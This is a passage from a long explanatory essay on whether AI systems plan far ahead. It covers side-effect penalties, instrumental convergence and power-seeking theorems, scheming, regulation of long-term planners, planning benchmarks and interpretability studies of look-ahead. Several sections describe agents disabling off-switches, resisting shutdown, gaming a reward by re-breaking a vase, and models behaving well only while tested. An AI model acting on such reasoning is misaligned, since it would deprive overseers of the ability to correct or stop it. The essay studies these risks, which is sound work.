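Every Q value in the formula is a prediction of what the robot could still achieve after an action. The agents that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 lived in small simulated grids and learned these values over 6,000 practice runs, acting at random in the first 4,000. A simulated agent can push a crate into a corner many times to learn that it gets stuck there, but a real robot could not keep breaking real vases to learn what happens.

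A test with an off-switch shows that a penalty can miss most of an action's effect if it looks only one step ahead. The agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose the penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in the experiments. If the agent disables the switch at once, the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. If it does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because it could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on forever and being shut down is 250.

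The version of the agent that made only a one-step comparison disabled the switch at ordinary settings of λ. Another version, which had a perfect model of its world, compared what would happen up to the ninth step if it disabled the switch and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. Because this comparison included the shutdown, the penalty was large and the agent left the switch alone. It also passed the other four tests. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty failed three of the five, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the switch.

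The penalty thus depends on the foresight that a short-sighted machine lacks. Designers no longer have to list every harm, but the robot still needs a model that includes whatever it might harm, unlike the mopping robot, whose model left out people. Even then, the penalty measures harm only indirectly, through changes in what the robot can do. A painful knock from which the resident soon recovers may leave the robot's later options almost unchanged.

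The penalty's effect also depends on the comparison it uses. An agent that compared each state with the starting state interfered with a passing pallet, because any change from the start counted against it. Another agent, which compared its results with a world in which it had never acted, rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both errors. The penalty also has to count gains in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping shutdown.

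### Penalties for language model agents

Researchers have since tried side-effect penalties on agents built from language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents can grant favours that help one team but may damage the work of an absent team. Without a penalty, 43.9% of the favours granted in situations designed as traps caused harm. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced this to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The harm figure is a share of the favours granted, so refusing requests at random would not have lowered it. The agents must have refused the more harmful requests or carried out the rest more safely. This penalty is less general than the one in *Conservative Agency* because the researchers specified in advance which harm to penalize.

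The same study tested automatic checks that told the agents about errors their earlier edits had caused elsewhere. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents find safer ways to grant a favour. An agent can use the feedback to repair a broken program, but it comes too late if the damage is permanent.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) address other weaknesses of attainable utility preservation. That method requires the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models, and raise or lower λ according to the harm observed so far. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target if the harm is visible and a safe default action exists. They acknowledge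 that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. As with Wiener's bottle factory, the correction comes only after a loss has been observed, which is too late if the first loss is large enough.

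## The case that the danger begins with long-range planning

Knight Capital's staff eventually stopped the Power Peg program, which did nothing to prevent them. A machine that could plan further ahead might have resisted. Gaining resources, deceiving people and staying switched on all bring their benefits later, so a machine that plans only a minute ahead has no use for them. Some researchers conclude that a machine with such a short horizon can cause accidents, but that the worst dangers, above all a machine that works against the people trying to control it, begin with long-range planning.

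### Steps that help with almost any goal

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the argument. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that even a robot built only to play chess will resist shutdown unless its designers take great care. In a talk the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He called such tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

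Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, expressed each drive as a single if-then statement. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while switched off, then it should try to stay on. If more resources would improve its chess, it should try to get them. The same reasoning applies to making copies of itself, improving its algorithms and resisting any change to its goal.

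Each of these conditionals contains a prediction, and the argument works only for a robot that makes the prediction itself. An ordinary chess program may search 20 moves ahead without finding a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because its model of the world contains only pieces and squares. Omohundro acknowledged this condition in his talk, saying that a system will see why it should make its goals clear to its future versions if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions".

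The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims, or *instrumental goals*, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want.

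Bostrom's thesis assumes foresight, since he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For self-preservation, he adds that the agent's final goal must extend some way into the future. To have a reason to preserve itself, an agent therefore needs both the ability to predict distant results and a goal that those results affect. A weather model predicts several days ahead but has no goal, and a robot whose only goal is to clean the floor this morning has no reason to survive past noon, however good its forecasts are.

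An agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after it has met that goal. In Bostrom's example, an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them repeatedly, since each check slightly raises its confidence that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do.

### How the horizon changes the calculation

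Suppose the mopping robot earns one point for every minute of mopping, and its owner plans to switch it off for good after 50 minutes. The robot can prevent this by barricading the switch, but it earns nothing while it builds the barricade.

With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, 50 minutes of mopping are worth 9.95 points. If the barricade takes one minute, mopping forever from the second minute is worth 9 points, so the robot ignores the switch and mops. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 50 minutes are worth 39.5 points, while mopping forever from the fifty-first minute is worth 60.5. This robot would spend all 50 minutes on the barricade if building it took that long.

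The short-sighted robot leaves the switch alone only because a barricade would take time away from mopping. If it could disable the switch without losing any time, it would gain about 0.05 points even at a discount factor of 0.9, so a planner that maximizes its total points would disable it. A planner that cut its rollouts off after 40 minutes would gain nothing from disabling the switch.

Discounting also doesn't end the pursuit of resources. Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate discourages investment. But if sending out a space probe is worthwhile today, sending out another in 100 million years is worthwhile too, because discounting shrinks the value of the investment and the return by the same factor. The relevant delay is the one between the investment and its return.

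### The power-seeking theorem

Critics replied that these arguments project human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responded mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a fixed set of states and actions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper examined which actions are optimal for most reward functions, that is, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

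In a small example of the mechanism, an agent has two moves. One leads to a state called "off", where the agent stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can go to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. Each state has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

A fully myopic agent, with a discount factor of 0, compares the reward at "off" with the reward at the hub. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent goes to the hub in half of all cases. A fully far-sighted agent, which counts only its long-run average reward, ignores the hub's own reward and compares "off" with the best of A, B and C. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so this agent goes to the hub in three cases out of four.

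For discount factors in between, the agent goes to the hub if

(1 − γ)h + γm > r

where *h* is the reward at the hub, *m* is the highest reward among A, B and C, and *r* is the reward at "off". If all rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *h* averages 1/2 and *m* averages 3/4, and the chance that the agent goes to the hub works out as 1/2 + γ/4. It is 62.5% at a discount factor of 0.5 and 72.5% at 0.9. The tendency thus grows steadily with foresight and has no threshold below which it vanishes, except at exactly 0. It also grows with the number of options. With 99 end states beyond the hub, a far-sighted agent would avoid "off" 99% of the time.

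Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward per step that an agent acting optimally could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In this example, "off" has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4, whatever the discount factor. A myopic agent has just as many opportunities at the hub as a far-sighted agent does, but those opportunities don't affect its choice.

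The theorem holds even when rewards aren't independent and random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off", A, B and C in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then across the reshufflings of any reward function, the larger set is optimal at least as often as the smaller one, provided the sets don't overlap in certain ways. Shutdown is usually a single outcome with no way out, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so an agent that maximizes average reward tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unlike the game's real score.

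The theorem covers avoiding shutdown better than it covers taking power from other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

### How much follows from the theorem

Trained systems are rarely optimal, and real environments are larger and messier than a finite process that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to generalize. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some results to slightly suboptimal policies, but a trained neural network may be far from optimal, or may have learned habits that don't amount to maximizing anything.

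Designers also try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour rather than picking them at random, and the theorem cannot show how often they will fail. Turner and colleagues answer that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about engineering is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals for the sake of argument and still finds that much less follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that resources would be useful to Sia if she had them, and that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his own aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. If Sia's only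 goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would just delay the delivery.

Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random and she faces a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. A bias towards keeping options open appears once more choices follow the first. This agrees with the hub example, where the myopic agent was evenly split and the advantage came entirely from later choices. Gallow's results therefore support the claim about planning in the case he is criticizing.

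Gallow disagrees with it about what the bias leads to, because an option can leave Sia more choices and still put her survival at risk. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that she faces the same choice again each time she survives. If there are at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, since she can stop at any one of the ten rounds or never stop. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, so if every plan is equally likely to suit her desires best, she will gamble with her life in the first round ten times out of eleven. Gallow also points out that a bias can make an outcome more likely while leaving it unlikely. He concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

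Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but other philosophers dispute even that. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to take the means to it. They may be right about rationality, but the kind of planner described earlier scores its rollouts by its present goal. If it predicts that changing its goal will lead to less chess, it gives the change a low score, whether or not rationality requires this.

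### Goals that outlast training

Deception also depends on how far ahead a model's goals reach. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Training rewards a model for what happens within an episode, such as one conversation or one task. A model whose goals concern only the current episode gains nothing from being trusted later, so Carlsmith treats goals that extend beyond the episode as a requirement for this kind of scheming.

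He considers two ways a model might acquire a long-range goal. It might do so by accident, before it understands that it is in training. Or training might favour the goal, because a model with the goal of gaining power later has a reason to score well in training. Neither possibility shows that such goals will arise. But training directly counters a long-range goal only when the goal leads the model to give up reward within the episode, and a careful schemer would avoid doing that.

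### Restricting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and evade their control. They don't think tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

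The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow, explains why testing is difficult in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (CHAI, 2024). To find out whether a system would bypass human control, testers may have to give it the chance to do so. A real chance makes the test dangerous, but a capable planner may recognize a fake one and behave well until the test is over. Good results are therefore weak evidence in the cases that matter most, which is the best argument for a rule that applies before anyone builds the system.

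Such a rule needs a way to identify long-term planners. The discount factor can't identify them, because developers commonly set it to 1 when they train language models, even for very short episodes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI agents, proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could record these sequences from outside without determining how the agent plans. But a record of past actions wouldn't reveal an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity.

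Russell's slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, feature a robot that protects its off-switch because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He has also worked on a remedy, which leaves planning in place but makes the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good for her, the average is 6. A robot that foresees this has a reason to let her use the switch. The result assumes that she judges the action correctly, and the incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is good.

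Bengio would keep long-range prediction but remove the goals. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain what it has observed, with a second part that answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. The system would not act in the world or try to bring anything about. It could help with research and serve as a guardrail for other systems, estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

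The proposal relies on the fact that dangerous planning requires both a forecast and a goal. But it leaves a loophole, since anyone could ask the system which action would most probably achieve some aim, carry out the answer and ask again. A few lines of ordinary code could automate this, and the combination would be a long-term planning agent. So the system's safety would depend on who had access to it and what they connected it to.

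### From "cannot plan" to "not a threat"

LeCun accepts the same premise but argues that language models cannot plan, and so cannot take over anything. He thinks it is premature to worry about controlling superhuman machines before anyone has a design for a machine as clever as a house cat.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems group in Utrecht, makes a related argument about Omohundro's chess robot. A program can pursue only what is in the space it searches, and a chess program searches chess positions. This is a good reply to the claim that existing chess programs are dangerous, but a much weaker one when applied to a software agent that can run commands, because its possible actions include copying files and starting other programs.

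LeCun's inference rules out a deliberate takeover by a system that cannot plan, though not an accident like Knight Capital's. It is reassuring only while systems cannot plan, and companies, including LeCun's own, are working to build ones that can. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in May 2024 that companies were shifting their focus to general systems that can act autonomously and pursue goals. For machines that can plan, LeCun has to rely on his other argument, that engineers will give them safe objectives.

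In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Omohundro and Bostrom can agree, because their argument doesn't involve such a wish. The far-sighted agent in the example avoids "off" three times out of four without placing any value on power or survival.

### The foresight that prevents harm

Machines need foresight to avoid doing harm, which is a serious objection to restricting it. The power-seeking theorem illustrates this. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, and note that optimal policies tend not to break the vase at once, because breaking it closes off options. The arithmetic in the worked example stays the same if "off" is renamed "vase broken", so the myopic robot breaks the vase in half of all cases and the far-sighted one in a quarter.

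A far-sighted robot protects its own options, which may not be the ones its owner cares about. Once it has no further use for a vase, for example, it has no reason to be careful with it. But penalties for side effects also need foresight to work. Under the same kind of penalty, an agent that compared outcomes only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, while one that looked several steps ahead left the switch alone.

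## Do present language models plan ahead?

LeCun's dismissal of the danger of a takeover by language models depends on his claim that they cannot plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has also argued that they can't, and his group produced the best-known tests of the claim. The results supported him in 2023, but by 2026 the best models were solving as many planning problems as programs written solely for planning, although people had already specified what every action in these problems does.

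### Blocksworld and its disguise

In Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A solver that doesn't look ahead might move C to the table and put A on B, since that achieves half of the goal. But B now has A on top of it, so the solver has to take A off again before it can put B on C. A solver that foresees this builds the tower from the bottom up, in six actions:

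1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses different words for the actions and conditions. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". "Planet" means that a block is on the table, "province" that nothing is on top of it, and "harmony" that the hand is empty. The solution above becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B.

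A classical planner is a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It treats every name as an arbitrary label, so the disguise does not affect it. A language model that solves the first version but not the second is probably relying on text about blocks in its training data. The disguise can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to planning. A safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to one disguised problem, rating it a medium risk of dangerous content, according to an appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

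Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). With problems written in the style of a formal planning language, GPT-4 solved 106 ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 3 disguised ones. In comparison, 39 of 50 human participants found a valid plan for an ordinary problem. According to *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of test problems, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems disguised with misleading words and 12 of 600 disguised with random strings. The group concluded that GPT-4's success with ordinary blocks probably came from pattern matching. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* reports that another model tended to ignore the disguise and go back to writing the original block actions.

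Kambhampati also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be reasoning in any principled way, because it spends the same amount of time on every token, however hard the problem (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). This is a fair point about a model that answers at once. But a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, and it can write more of them for harder problems.

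*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. These problems had only three to five blocks and took 2 to 16 steps to solve. The amount of reasoning text that o1-preview produced did not correspond to how much search a problem needed, so it probably wasn't searching the way a classical planner does.

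### Language models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder problems, 45 in each of eight settings from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and running a lift. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model got one attempt per problem, without tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners got 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. For the disguised version, the team replaced every name with a random string.

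| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved one more problem than LAMA, the planner researchers most often use for such comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model the team added later, also beat Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. When the problems were disguised, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer.

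Gemini 3.1 Pro might still have been remembering similar problems from its training. In four of the eight settings, its reasoning text shows that it often recognized a disguised problem from its structure, for instance by noticing that a grid with things to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban. In the other four it never recognized the problem, yet the disguise reduced its total in those settings only from 141 to 134. Memory for particular problems therefore can't explain most of its success.

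The plans were long, but many probably needed little foresight. In Blocksworld, the model often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method works for any number of blocks and doesn't require comparing alternatives. Corrêa et al. note that language models do best where the actions repeat. In one such setting, where the task is to collect spanners and tighten nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30.

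Sokoban is a better test of foresight, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a box pushed into a corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

The classical planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically take seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which is harder.

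The most important limit is that every prompt fully described the available actions and their effects. The models had to find a plan, but they didn't have to work out what an action does or which facts matter, which is where Dennett's robots failed.

### Long puzzles and small errors

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail once a puzzle becomes long enough, and described their apparent thinking as an illusion. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023.

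In a reply the same month, Alex Lawsen argued that some required answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These are real flaws in the test, though they probably don't explain every failure.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a different reply in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They pointed out that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before they go wrong. In their view, the models have the right plan but make a mistake carrying it out. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, because a short rule generates all the moves and ten discs take no more foresight than three. It is less convincing for puzzles without such a rule, where a correct beginning doesn't show that the model has worked out the end.

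Even rare slips are enough to ruin a long answer. If errors are independent and the model never repairs one, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is its reliability per step. That chance falls to one half when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires at least 1,023 moves, so the model's chance of completing it is about 1 in 29,000 at 99% reliability and 36% at 99.9%.

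Sinha and colleagues conclude from this arithmetic that a seemingly trivial gain on short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Once a model is fairly reliable, cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it finish tasks about ten times as long.

One experiment measured execution separately from planning by giving models both the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

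The model's accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because it had to read more and more text. The researchers found another cause when they inserted wrong totals into earlier turns of the conversation and the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models coped better with long text but were still prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a series of errors with more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect.

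Reasoning also let the models do far more additions within a single answer. GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly managed at most six. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies roughly one mistake in 10,000 additions. This shows that the model can carry out a plan accurately, but it doesn't test foresight, since the researchers supplied the plan and an addition never rules out a later option.

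### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent starts to fail at it. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. An agent's *task time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The agent may take much less time than the person, or more.

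METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about the longest horizon its tasks can measure, and METR regards any higher figure as unreliable.

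As Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) note in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, METR warns that time horizons do not measure how long an agent can work independently, and that organizations can't assume they can delegate every task shorter than the horizon. METR also finds that agents do worse on less structured tasks.

The figures also do not measure how far ahead an agent plans. An agent repairing a large program can run the tests, read the first error message, change a line and run the tests again. After 200 rounds the program may work, even if the agent never predicted anything beyond the next test.

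Such checking can let an agent complete tasks ten times as long without predicting any further ahead. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so it has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if it repaired nothing.

Checking the result of an action doesn't help with a mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An agent can avoid such a mistake only by predicting the result or by having a habit that happens to prevent it. A time horizon is a single number that combines successes due to checking, prediction and habit.

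### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a system predicted a result or acted from habit, so some researchers have looked for predictions inside neural networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the explicit search through possible moves that the program normally uses. The network alone gives each legal move in a position a probability in a single pass, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

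In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's later move somewhere. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine one square at a time.

They used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, for instance one with a piece added or removed, then ran it on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered run. If the network needed the information on that square, the probability it gives the correct first move should drop.

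Overwriting the square of the third move, h4 in the example, had the same average effect as reducing that probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also overwrote the other squares, except the one they had altered and the target of the first move. The largest effect among these squares averaged the equivalent of a drop from 50% to only 37%.

The team then blocked a single connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, changing one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple decoder, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

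This is strong evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone building in a search. But Jenner and colleagues tested the network only on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker one doesn't, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move in a chess network and faint traces of the seventh (the player's own fourth, since the count includes the opponent's moves), which seems to be near the limit. The network also considers alternatives. When there were two good lines of play and Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often chose the other.

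A network may also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move the same network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final layer chose another. The network still represented the solution's later moves, and interfering with those representations still had an effect, so the look-ahead was working.

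Most of these solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the final layers usually replaced them with a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the network to reduce its learned preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network had predicted the winning line, but this preference, which is sensible in most games, led it to choose a different move.

### Plans for boxes and rhymes

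*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar evidence from an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent learned from rewards and had no built-in world model or planning procedure. Researchers used probes to find plans in its internal numbers, including predictions of the long-term effects of its actions. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent also did better with extra time to compute. Its method strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time.

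The chess and Sokoban networks were each trained on a single game with a few fixed rules. The clearest example of planning in a language model comes from a study Anthropic published in March 2025. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that internal features standing for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it considered rhymes in advance instead of writing word by word and looking for one only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the middle of the line as well as the end. They also inserted unrelated words into 25 poems at the same point, and in 70% of cases the model ended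 its line with the inserted word. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 openly available models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers for lines ending in one sound and for lines ending in another, then added this difference at the end of the first line. Without this change, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

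Maar and his co-authors also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. They removed the last word from second lines the models had written and had the models fill it in without seeing the first line. All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

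In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) are more cautious. They gave 14 open models the first line of a couplet to complete, such as one ending in "fright". At the line break, they replaced the model's internal numbers with those from a version of the line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with "fear" in up to 63% of attempts. The replacement had almost no effect in the other 13 models, although in the largest of them, probes could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Most of these models changed their rhyme only if the researchers replaced the numbers at "fright" itself.

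These results are compatible, since Maar and his co-authors used whichever position worked best, the last word or the line break. Most models probably draw on the first line's last word as they write, so that its sound influences the words leading up to the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning more strictly, requiring an early representation of the later word that influences every word leading up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" comes close to meeting that definition, but a representation of the rhyming sound alone doesn't meet it, because the model may not have chosen a word yet.

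If language models plan ahead without writing the plan down, they do so only over short distances. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. When they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Models can plan much further by writing the plan down, which is how reasoning models produced valid plans of several hundred steps.

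### How narrow the planning is

This evidence shows that some language models can plan to some extent. Some prepare for a word before they reach it, and the best can match classical planners on new problems with meaningless names. The evidence also shows that a network can look ahead even if its designers did not build in a search. LeCun's reassurance about takeovers therefore needs another basis, at least for tasks done on a computer.

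The evidence doesn't contradict a narrower claim, LeCun's view that language models predict poorly in the physical world, where nobody can write down the effects of every action. In every case where a system clearly planned over many steps, either a game fixed the possible actions and their effects or the prompt listed them. The tests of long tasks are less restricted, but they don't show how far ahead the agent predicted.

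The planning tests also scored only whether a plan was valid and reached its goal. A model could pass all 360 problems without considering any effect that the goal doesn't mention.

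## Do present agents and robots see consequences outside their task?

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gives an example of a harmful consequence outside a robot's task. A household robot opens a window to let out smoke. The smoke clears, but the wind blows loose papers into a spill, which spreads the mess and creates new hazards.

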